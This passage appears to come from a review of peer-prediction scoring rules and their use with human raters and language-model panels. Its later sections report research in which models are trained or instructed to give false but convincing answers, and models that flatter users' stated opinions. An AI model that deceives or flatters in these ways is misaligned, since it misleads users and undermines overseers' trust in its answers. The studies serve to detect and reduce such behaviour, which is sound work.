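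The third and fourth rules kept most groups from coordinating on a fixed answer but did not make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players reported almost at random at some point. Under the fourth, players earned an average of 57 cents per round, more than the 50 cents expected if everyone had been honest.

The comparison with flat pay is somewhat unfair to peer prediction. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, so players on flat pay had nothing to gain from lying or guessing. A rater who has to read a long answer can save time by skipping it, and flat pay gives them no reason to read it. The players also had many rounds with the same partners, which gave them time to learn to coordinate. An organiser could make coordination harder by changing the partners and hiding past reports.

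The wording may have mattered too. Gao, Mao and colleagues avoided words like "lying" and told players that they could claim to have either sweet. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, show how much such wording can matter, in an experiment unrelated to labelling data. Their 159 participants at a Texas laboratory played workers and employers. Each worker privately learned whether they were a beginner or an expert, and pairs of workers then reported their levels to an employer. A beginner earned the same whatever they reported, but claiming to be an expert doubled the other worker's pay at the employer's expense.

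When the two reports were called "Option A" and "Option B", beginners chose the truthful one 20% of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", they told the truth 65% of the time. The difference was smaller, 27% against 51%, in a version that let workers decline to answer. Many people will apparently give up the gain from coordinating if it requires an outright lie, although about a third of beginners still lied. A rater who follows a shared cue may not feel that they are lying.

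### Effort and accuracy

In peer betting, raters bet on whether the share of yes answers will be higher or lower than expected. It is one of the few methods that researchers have tested by explaining the payments fully and giving no hint that honesty is best. Lehmann describes an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and his co-authors in which participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before answering, they could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from that box. People who bet on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the correct answer. Those who did more tasks also chose the right box more often.

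In this experiment, the payment increased effort, and the extra effort led to more correct answers. A second study by the same team found instead that peer betting affected honesty, increasing admissions of having broken infection-control guidance by 10%. Participants paid by peer betting also reported understanding the task less well than those on flat pay.

The peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rare answers, has had two small trials. Goran Radanovic and colleagues used a version of it in 2016 to pay for peer grading in a real class, and a later team used one to collect self-reported information from online workers. Both teams told participants the rule's basic features. According to Lehmann, both found a slight but statistically significant improvement in data quality, though it isn't clear whether participants understood how the payment worked.

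*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) may be the most relevant study for labelling. It tested 14 ways of motivating people to rate online content. Lehmann reports that people who heard about the truth serum rated more accurately than people paid by a scoring rule for accuracy. This suggests that a promise can improve labels as well as reduce lying, but it also makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the formula. Baillon and colleagues found a weaker effect in a survey with one answer already selected. People who had heard about the truth serum kept that answer slightly less often, perhaps because they paid more attention.

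Ezra Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make ten forecasts each. Some received flat pay, some earned more for being right, and some earned more for matching the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. The last group was more accurate than the group on flat pay. It was about as accurate as the group paid for being right, spent as much time and consulted as many sources. But its members were trying to match people they knew to be better informed, and an organiser who can already identify such people has solved much of the problem.

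### Neighbours in India

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested the robust Bayesian truth serum, the version for small groups, on 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India. The owners ranked themselves and about four neighbours by profits, income and other characteristics, and the researchers compared the rankings with survey data on the same people. When owners knew that their rankings would help decide who received a $100 grant, the correlation with the survey data was 30% to 34% lower than when the rankings were only for research, because the owners favoured themselves, their relatives and their friends.

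Truth serum payments made people's rankings of others substantially more accurate and reduced this favouritism. They did little to improve the accuracy of people's reports about themselves, perhaps because winning the grant was worth more to them than the payment. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

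In a related experiment, Roth and Rigol (*Paying for the Truth*, 2016) asked Indian farmers about their neighbours and used the answers to award cash prizes. When the farmers were not paid for accuracy, they lied in favour of family and friends. Payments based on other farmers' reports improved accuracy about as much as payments based on later checks. These two studies are the strongest evidence that such payments can work outside a laboratory when raters have a reason to hide what they know.

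### Did most raters know the answer?

None of these experiments was designed to test what happens when most raters lack the relevant knowledge. Everyone who flipped a coin, received a sweet or learned that they were a beginner knew the truth about their own case, so those experiments tested only whether they would report it. The business owners in Amravati knew each other well and had visited each member of their group an average of 22 times in the previous month. In the marble experiment, nobody knew the answer at first, but anyone could learn more by doing extra tasks, and no misleading cue pointed the majority towards the wrong box.

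Three of Weaver and Prelec's invented items come closest to the case of an uninformed majority. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group claimed to recognise the grammatical term "interjunction", 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* and 36% the film *School for Dogs*. The figure was below 20% for every other invented item. These three resemble real things, such as interjections and the film *Hotel for Dogs*, and Weaver and Prelec think many people honestly believed they knew them.

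The resemblance acted as a shared cue, and paying for honesty made practically no difference, since the control group's rates were about the same. The majority label for "interjunction" was wrong even though most of the people paid to tell the truth probably did so.

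## Do these methods beat majority voting among language models?

Language models are convenient raters because they answer thousands of questions cheaply, the same models can answer every question, and they don't have to be paid to answer honestly. Developers already use the models' majority answer as a label, for example to mark which of two chatbot replies is better, and some train models directly on these labels.

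### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without answer labels. The model attempts each question many times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes it learned from, presumably because what it learns from questions the majority got right carries over to other questions. Later methods such as *TTVS* (2026) kept the same reward.

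*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this training rewards the most common answer even when it is wrong, so that answer's share of the votes grows from round to round.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The first is too few attempts. If a model gives the correct answer 55% of the time and a single wrong answer 45% of the time, a majority vote over 15 attempts still picks the wrong answer about 35% of the time. More attempts fix this. The second cause is that the model's most likely answer is wrong, in which case more attempts make the vote more likely to pick that answer.

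### Correlations instead of predictions

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the surprisingly popular rule to panels of language models. The organiser predicts each model's answers from how the models' answers correlated across a large set of questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another. If Phi-4 answers B, the organiser predicts GPT-4o's answer by counting what GPT-4o said on the questions where Phi-4 said B. The organiser doesn't need to know any correct answers to do this.

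Before counting, they shuffle each question's options so that the letters carry no meaning and the only information left is how often two models agree. If two models agree on 80% of two-option questions, one model's vote for an answer is treated as predicting an 80% chance that the other will vote for it too.

The original rule then picks the answer whose votes most exceed the predicted number. Ai and colleagues' inverse surprisingly popular rule does the same, but calculates the predictions as if each model had given a different answer from the one it gave. With *N* models and *K* options, the score of answer *s* is

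$$\text{votes}(s)-\sum_{i}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\neq a_j}P(A_i=s\mid A_j=a),$$

where $A_i$ is model *i*'s answer and $a_j$ is what model *j* actually answered on this question.

In their example, four models choose between two options. Two models are always right, and the other two guess at random. The two accurate models always agree, while every other pair agrees half the time. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied 2 to 2.

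Under the original rule, the predicted chance that a good model votes for the correct answer is the average of 100% (from the other good model) and 50% twice (from the guessers), or 2/3. For each guesser it is 1/2. These chances add up to 2.33 predicted votes for the correct answer. It got only 2, so the rule picks the wrong answer. The inverse rule calculates predictions as if each model had voted the other way. The good models' predictions for each other drop from 100% to zero, and the predicted total falls to 1.67. The correct answer's 2 votes now exceed the prediction, so the rule picks it.

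Every rule gets the right answer except on the quarter of questions where both guessers are wrong. On those questions, majority voting ties and a coin toss makes it right half the time, while the original rule is always wrong and the inverse rule is always right. Overall, majority voting is therefore right 7/8 of the time, the original rule 3/4 of the time, and the inverse rule always.

With two options, the inverse rule reduces to a weighted vote in which each model's weight is its average rate of agreement with the others. The original rule, when it uses correlations, instead weights each model by its average rate of disagreement with the others. In the example, the good models get a weight of 2/3 under the inverse rule and 1/3 under the original rule, while the guessers get 1/2 under both.

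### Where did the misleading majority go?

Ai and colleagues prove that the correct answer's average lead over its expected votes is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting and smallest under the original rule. This seems to contradict the proof by Prelec and colleagues because the two proofs rest on different assumptions. Ai and colleagues assume that the options are shuffled, that every model is at least as accurate as random guessing, and that the models err independently given the correct answer.

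These assumptions rule out questions like the one about Philadelphia. On that question, most raters vote "yes" whichever answer is correct, so "yes" needs 83% of the votes to win. Shuffling the options hides which one is "yes", so each gets half the votes on average and the threshold returns to 50%. The other two assumptions exclude questions that each rater has only a one-in-three chance of answering correctly. Under these assumptions, a majority can be wrong only by chance, and a model that often agrees with the others is probably a good one, but the original rule gives it less weight.

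They also prove a version in which questions vary in difficulty, but it assumes that every model does at least as well as chance even on the hardest question. They attribute the result to language models being more capable than human crowds and having weaker systematic biases. That may be so, but the theorem assumes it and so can't be evidence for it.

A larger average lead also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. With two options and equally accurate models, the three rules always choose the same answer, even though their average leads differ.

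In a simulation with 10,000 two-option questions and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting got 85.1% right, the original rule 79.9% and the inverse rule 90.5%. The best single model got 90.3%. The three rules always give the same answer here when three or more models agree, so they differ only on 2–2 ties, which occur on about 21% of questions. In a tie, majority voting picks at random, the inverse rule usually picks the answer of the more accurate pair, and the original rule usually picks that of the less accurate pair. Even log-odds weights based on the true accuracies, which scored 91.4%, never allow one model to outvote the other three.

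### Three data sets

Ai and colleagues then tested four real models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4) on three data sets. For UltraFeedback, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and for MMLU they answered four-option exam questions. For the third data set, from the Indian non-profit ARMMAN, they predicted whether a mother would listen to her next automated health message.

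Besides the inverse rule, they tried estimating each model's accuracy without labels and weighting its vote by the log-odds of that estimate. One version finds the accuracies that best explain the agreement rates, as in the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cal. The other treats the inverse rule's answers as correct and counts how often each model matches them. The two versions scored the same with these four models.

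| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 56,380 | 109,820 | 11,785 |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Original surprisingly popular rule | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Log-odds weights, estimated accuracies | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

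The best method beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These gains are small, but with so many questions they are too large to be due to chance. The Dawid-Skene method from 1979 achieves roughly half to three quarters of the gain. On MMLU, the best single model beat every method, though an organiser without labels would have to guess which model that was. The gains were generally larger when the panel included weaker models, up to 14 points in one case.

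Ai and colleagues compared the original rule with majority voting on 16 combinations of strong and weak models for each data set. The original rule did worse in all 16 on MMLU and in 12 on ARMMAN, but better in 15 on UltraFeedback. The theory can't explain the UltraFeedback result. With four models and two options, the original and inverse rules should break ties in opposite ways, so that one loses whatever the other gains, yet both usually beat majority voting on UltraFeedback. This may be partly because some of the weaker models strongly favoured one letter, which breaks the symmetry that the theory assumes.

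The most relevant test for a misleading majority is a subset of 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% of these right, the inverse rule 18.7% and the log-odds weights 24.8%. The log-odds weights made a large relative improvement but did no better than picking one of the four options at random, which would get 25%. On these questions, majority voting can be right only when the models split 2–2 between the wrong option and the right one and the tie is randomly broken in favor of the right one. Such splits must therefore make up about 34% of the questions, so better tie-breaking could account for the entire gain.

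### A correct minority among nine small models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a minority can win. The study used nine small models, each with at most three billion parameters, on 1,560 questions in general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. The models' individual accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%.

Their "jury" is a form of the Dawid-Skene method with one reliability per model. It can take eight answers from each model, so a model that answers A five times and B three times counts toward both to different degrees. The last column covers the one-third of questions on which at least one model gave the correct answer but the correct answer was not the single most common one.

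| Method | All questions | Correct answer most common | Correct answer not most common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 63.0% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Inverse rule | 69.1% | 98.5% | 27.4% |
| Jury, one answer per model | 72.3% | 94.0% | 45.3% |
| Jury, eight answers per model | 76.9% | 95.7% | 55.5% |

On the questions in the last column, an average of only 2.4 of the nine models gave the correct answer, but the jury chose it more than half the time. The jury also did about as well as the same voting rule with reliabilities measured on labelled questions. Part of the gain comes from the extra answers rather than the weights, since averaging all the models' answer shares with equal weights scored 71.4%.

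The panel suited the method because it contained a few good models and several poor ones, and the same models tended to be good throughout. The jury beat the best single model, which scored 75.0%, by only two points. Most of that gain came from mathematics, where a different model was the strongest.

The estimates can also go badly wrong. When each model gave one answer, Rozza and colleagues found a second solution that fitted the votes better than the one they used but got only about 9% of questions right. It treated the strongest models as unreliable and counted their votes against the answers they gave, much like the label swap described earlier. The method avoided this solution by initially assuming that every model is right 60% of the time. In panels of three, a version that gave each model's eight answers the combined weight of one collapsed to an average accuracy of 16% in 58 of 84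 cases. An organiser can detect this without labels, because the collapsed solutions rarely agree with the most common answer.

### Asking models to predict one another

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule in its original form, which uses stated predictions, in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, and also asked what percentage of language models would answer yes. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, events after the models' training, and expert topics from Humanity's Last Exam.

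None of the five rules tested, including majority voting and confidence weighting, consistently beat taking a single answer. On the questions about later events, all five did about as well as chance.

This doesn't contradict the gains that Ai and colleagues found. Three of the question sets had 100 questions and the fourth had 35. With 100 questions, the margin of error is around eight or nine percentage points, so an improvement of one or two points would be too small to detect. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also judged each question separately, without using the models' records on other questions to learn which models to trust. The other two studies got their improvements from those records.

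The results from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do suggest that language models don't meet the conditions the surprisingly popular rule needs. The rule depends on misinformed raters wrongly predicting how the panel will vote, but the models predicted the panel's votes much better than they judged the truth. If everybody in the Philadelphia example had correctly predicted a yes share of 67%, no answer would have been surprisingly popular. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found little sign of an expert minority that knows the answer and expects the others to miss it.

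On Humanity's Last Exam, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right on 80% of the questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this diagnostic check "inverse-SP", but it is unrelated to Ai and colleagues' rule. To use it, an organiser would have to know that the models do worse than chance on these questions, which requires having some of the correct answers. On the other question sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance.

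*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) suggests that polling models may help flag questions that need a search, a tool or a human check, though agreement among the models doesn't prove an answer.

### When models make the same mistake

When two models are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that when several models erred on a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, but the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35, so shared facts and misconceptions can't be the only cause of this agreement.

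Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Rozza and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This rate exceeded what independent errors would produce by 10.3 percentage points for models with a common lineage and 11.6 points for models without one. Adding a shared wrong answer, or "lure", to their statistical model made the results slightly worse.

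The inverse rule can give more weight to raters who share errors. In the earlier panel of 30 informed raters and 70 who follow a cue, cue-followers agree with the other raters 88% of the time, compared with 72% for informed raters, so the inverse rule gives cue-followers more weight. When the cue is misleading, the wrong answer gets 74% of the weight under this rule, compared with 70% of the votes under majority voting. The original rule, using the same correlations, produces an exact tie.

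The original rule could recover the correct labels from this panel if the raters stated their predictions. Correlations can't replace those predictions here, because they measure only how often raters differ on average, not which items informed raters recognise as misleading.

Ai and colleagues also tested less extreme panels, made up of a strong and a weak model from each of two families, and their methods still beat majority voting, by up to 7.7 points. Agreement across models can also be informative. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models judged twelve candidate answers from one strong model. Choosing the answer with the most support across models beat choosing the strong model's own most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 20 points on one and by 0.5 to 7.2 points on the others. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors, though it still finds a minimum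 level of shared errors.

Whether these methods beat majority voting probably depends on the kind of question. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently will usually disagree, and agreement is evidence that an answer is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because any two models that are wrong always give the same answer.

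In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use labelled questions to choose models that complement one another. They find that the most accurate model is often not the most useful one to add, and that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to choose better.

### Training a model to pick the minority answer

All the rules so far count answers without using the reasoning behind them. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to read eight attempted solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. The model may adopt one of the eight, combine several or correct their mistakes. During training it received a reward only if its final answer matched the known correct answer.

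The choice of training examples affected accuracy. Zhao and colleagues kept every set of eight solutions in which the most common answer was wrong, and added half as many sets in which it was right. The model trained on this mix scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 45.9% for majority voting. Training only on sets with a wrong majority gave 46.1%, and training on all the sets, most of which had a correct majority, gave 46.7%. Without this training, the same model scored 44.9%, so asking it to review the solutions was not enough to beat majority voting.

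The trained model also beat majority voting on three other competitions, by about three to five points. Each competition had only 30 problems, although Zhao and colleagues averaged over many samples of solutions. The improvement was largest when the attempts disagreed widely. When most attempts agreed, the trained model did about as well as majority voting.

This approach can succeed where vote counting can't, because a flawed step in a solution is evidence against its answer no matter how many other attempts share that answer. But training the model takes about 40,000 problems with known answers. The trained model worked on solutions from a stronger model than the one that produced its training solutions, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. For judgments such as which reply is more helpful, the organiser often has no correct answers to train on.

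Shared errors still limit what the trained model can do. On AIME 2025, only 61% of problems had a correct solution among the eight attempts. On the rest, the model would have had to find the answer itself, starting from eight wrong solutions.

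## Can scores based on peers' answers train and evaluate language models?

Developers can train a language model with a payment rule such as the Bayesian truth serum by using the amount the rule would pay a person as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training should then push the model towards the answers that get the highest reward. Developers can also use such scores to rank models whose answers nobody can check.

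### Surprisingly likely answers and paid judges

An early attempt needed only one model. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, borrowed from the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on an answer that is rare in general. The score of answer *r* to question *q* is

$$\frac{P(r\mid q)}{P(r\mid \text{“?”})},$$

where the denominator is the probability that the model gives the answer after seeing nothing but a question mark. Suppose someone asks which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible. A model may well say an apple because so many people do, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit. The ratio favours answers that this particular question makes much more likely than usual.

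Goel tested the score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The language model LLaMA-2 7B answered 34% correctly when it picked the most probable answer and 58% when it picked the answer with the highest ratio. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56% on science questions, but fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. The correct answer to those is often "I have no comment", which presumably scores poorly because it is about as likely after any other question. The same model gained only one and five percentage points on two ordinary reasoning tests, so the choice of TruthfulQA, like that of the state capitals, makes the correction look more useful than it usually is.

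Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used several models. One model answers a question, and three others judge whether the answer is correct. To pay a pair of judges, the organiser splits the items into two batches and counts the verdicts in each. If both judges said "correct" *a* times and "incorrect" *d* times, and they disagreed *b* times one way and *c* times the other, the payment is

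$$(a_1d_1-b_1c_1)\,(a_2d_2-b_2c_2).$$

With four items in each batch, two judges who always agree and call half the answers correct earn 4 × 4 = 16. A judge who calls everything correct earns zero. A judge who reverses every verdict still earns 16 because the two minus signs cancel, so the payment doesn't distinguish honest verdicts from reversed ones.

Over ten rounds, the game adjusts how likely each judge is to give each verdict, without changing the models' weights, and then takes a majority vote. On MMLU, the exam questions used in the previous section, this raised accuracy to 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative tested. On a set of difficult school science questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.0%. One judge improved from 57% to 86% on the science questions, while the strongest improved only from 83% to 85%. The game therefore seems mainly to bring weak judges closer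 to strong ones.

The theory assumes that judges err independently, and the proof that they converge to honesty also assumes that they start close to it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

### Does one answer help to predict another?

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen, scores an answer by how much it helps a third model predict somebody else's answer. The third model, which they call the expert, can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. The method works as follows:

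1. Several participants answer the same question, typically with an explanation of several hundred words.
2. The expert sees three earlier questions with the answers that two participants gave. It then sees the new question and the first participant's answer.
3. The organiser measures the probability that the expert gives to the second participant's actual answer.
4. The organiser repeats the measurement without showing the expert any of the first participant's answers.

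If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored, $A_t$ the answer to be predicted and $P_j$ the probability according to expert *j*, the first participant earns

$$\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t),$$

added up over all the other participants and all the experts. Experts can earn a reward too, for the accuracy of their predictions.

With an ideal expert, this score would identify the right answer in the Philadelphia model. An expert who knew the table of vote shares would expect 5/6 of raters to say yes before seeing any answers, 6/7 after seeing a yes and 5/7 after seeing a no. Because only two thirds of raters actually say yes, a yes earns −0.03 on average and a no earns +0.08. But the expert has to know how common each answer usually is, which a small language model may not know.

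Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first shows that if participants and experts share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. The second replaces the common prior with the assumption that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, nobody can then gain more than a small amount by lying, because a lie that would fool one expert is unlikely to fool a large and varied group.

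The second theorem can require many participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers and disagreement is mild, with the theorem's two measures of variation adding up to 1. To be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the formula requires 720 participants and 720 experts. The experiments used far fewer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

### Undoing deceptive training

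For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, answered the questions, one of them with instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many.

The researchers first trained the eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a model judge, which rates answers directly, recovered less, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

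So a very weak model can supply a useful training signal. However, three of the four participants were honest, so the score only had to identify the one deceiver. The same training had little effect on a model that had not first learned to deceive. It restored knowledge that the deceptive model already had, with no sign that it added any.

### Small experts and large deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. They compared copies of the same model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to give false but very convincing answers. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the size gap grew.

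The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can often work out the answer itself, so it learns little from other people's answers. A weak expert depends on those answers, so an honest one greatly improves its predictions and a misleading one makes them much worse.

To check whether honest answers score well only because they resemble each other and form the majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with models from three families, half of them deceptive. They found the same pattern, and also found it with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

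An honest answer can still be wrong, though. The table shows how closely each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
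| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a yes-or-no outcome, but this doesn't explain the negative correlations. With an expert of three or seven billion parameters, correct answers scored slightly lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best, so the method still needs some labels in practice.

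The correlation between average peer score and average accuracy also depends on the subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. General knowledge includes questions like the one about Philadelphia, where a minority may know better than the rest.

### If most participants deceive

Further tests varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. Even then, a participant generally scored higher by being honest than by joining the deceivers.

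Deceivers who work separately may invent different falsehoods, which makes their answers poor predictors of each other, whereas uninformed raters who follow a shared cue all make the same mistakes. In the earlier panel of 30 informed raters and 70 who follow a cue that is right on 60% of items, two random raters agree 83% of the time. If both labels are equally common, and the expert knows only this agreement rate and sees only labels, cue-followers score 0.32 per item and informed raters 0.06.

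Explanations might change this. A slide presentation of *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses the question of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is four, because travelling around a circle adds a turn. The question appeared in the SAT, a US college entrance test, in 1982, and the people who set it got it wrong.

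Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, while those who say three have no reason to expect anyone to say four. An explanation that mentions the tempting mistake would therefore help an expert predict both groups' answers. This is the best reason to hope that the score can favour an informed minority, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test it on a panel that had one.

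The slides also acknowledge two gaps. A participant earns nothing for reporting knowledge that is unrelated to anyone else's answers, so a lone expert has no reason to share it. Participants and experts could also collude. The slides suggest a larger and more varied group, possibly including people, as a remedy for both problems, but call such remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

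### A truth serum against flattery

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward, and the panel consisted of 64 answers from the same model.

The 1,000 true-or-false questions written for the experiment each included a statement in which a user gives an opinion. For each training question, the model produced 64 separate answers, each with a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The truth serum formula then scored each answer against all 64 answers and predictions. Training made answers with above-average scores more likely, without using any correct labels.

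This might work for the same reason as with human raters, because going against one's own signal lowers the expected score, even if the aim is to please a user. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one, even if some of the other answers are sycophantic too. They also prove that the group can't raise its information score by agreeing on a different way to answer, although reversing every answer would leave the score unchanged. They don't prove that training will lead to honest answers.

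The main test used SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, on 100 questions that it had not seen in training. The user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by two points, so the improvement came from the model keeping its original answers more often when shown the opinion, rather than from learning new facts.

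### Which part of the reward does the work?

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the reward removed and with other rules for computing it. The table shows the changes in percentage points when the model had to give only an answer.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian truth serum | −19.0 | +13 |
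| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Known correct labels | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum, fixed total payment | +0.2 | −5 |

The truth serum did about as well as training on correct labels. The information score alone made results worse, apparently because nothing kept the predictions accurate. During this training, the model began to give the same answer to every question. When the researchers asked it for a prediction as well as an answer, the user's opinion changed its answers 24 points less often, but only because it gave the same answer regardless of that opinion.

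The peer truth serum worked even though it doesn't use predictions and has a weaker guarantee for small groups than the robust truth serum, which failed. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the reward has to be higher for rarer answers, as it is in both successful rules. The robust versions reward an answer for fitting another rater's answer, however common that answer is, so a group that drifts towards the user's opinion isn't penalized.

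The result for the prediction score counts against this conjecture, because that score removed most of the sycophancy even though it doesn't depend on the model's answer and so can't reward rare ones. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have encouraged independent answers, or that accurate predictions may tend to accompany particular answers, but they tested neither idea. The robust scores are also noisier, because each depends on only two other answers instead of all 64, and this alone could explain why they failed. Each result comes from a single training run.

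The effect was smaller in other models. On the same kind of question, sycophancy hardly changed in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of three to four billion parameters. It fell by nine points in Phi-3, but the researchers had to use correct labels to choose a version of that model that had not begun to give the same answer to every question. All five models held their position longer under repeated pressure in conversations, though the overall change was statistically significant in only three.

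The method also requires a lot of computation. Ordinary training on labelled examples, in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer, used about an eightieth as much and left only 1% of answers susceptible to pressure. The truth serum is therefore worth using mainly when no labels are available.

### A model's belief and the truth

The 64 answers in this experiment all come from one model, so the share giving each answer depends only on the model and the prompt. In the Philadelphia model, by contrast, the share of raters who say yes depends on whether Philadelphia really is the capital, which is why the votes and predictions can reveal the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward pushes the model towards the answer its own knowledge best supports, and that if this answer is wrong, training preserves the error.

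A model that has wrongly learned that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania might give that answer in 58 of 64 attempts. The other six attempts come from the same model and may differ only by chance, so they are not an informed minority. If the truth serum works as intended, the model will keep answering Philadelphia under pressure, perhaps even when the user correctly suggests Harrisburg.

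Recovering a model's belief can still be very useful if the model knows more than the people who would otherwise label its answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for labels that a model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can guess each label from all the others. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

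$$\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled items})-\text{number of contradictions},$$

where $y_i$ is the label of item $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts. The second term rules out sets in which, for example, two different answers to one sum are both correct.

Models trained on these labels scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% at checking mathematics solutions, compared with 92.0% and 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. The method scored about 80% at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, while people scored 60%. No way of combining the human raters' labels could have used patterns that none of them had noticed.

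Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method could not solve. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model had no information about this preference, so its labels could be perfectly consistent without matching it, and the method did no better than guessing.

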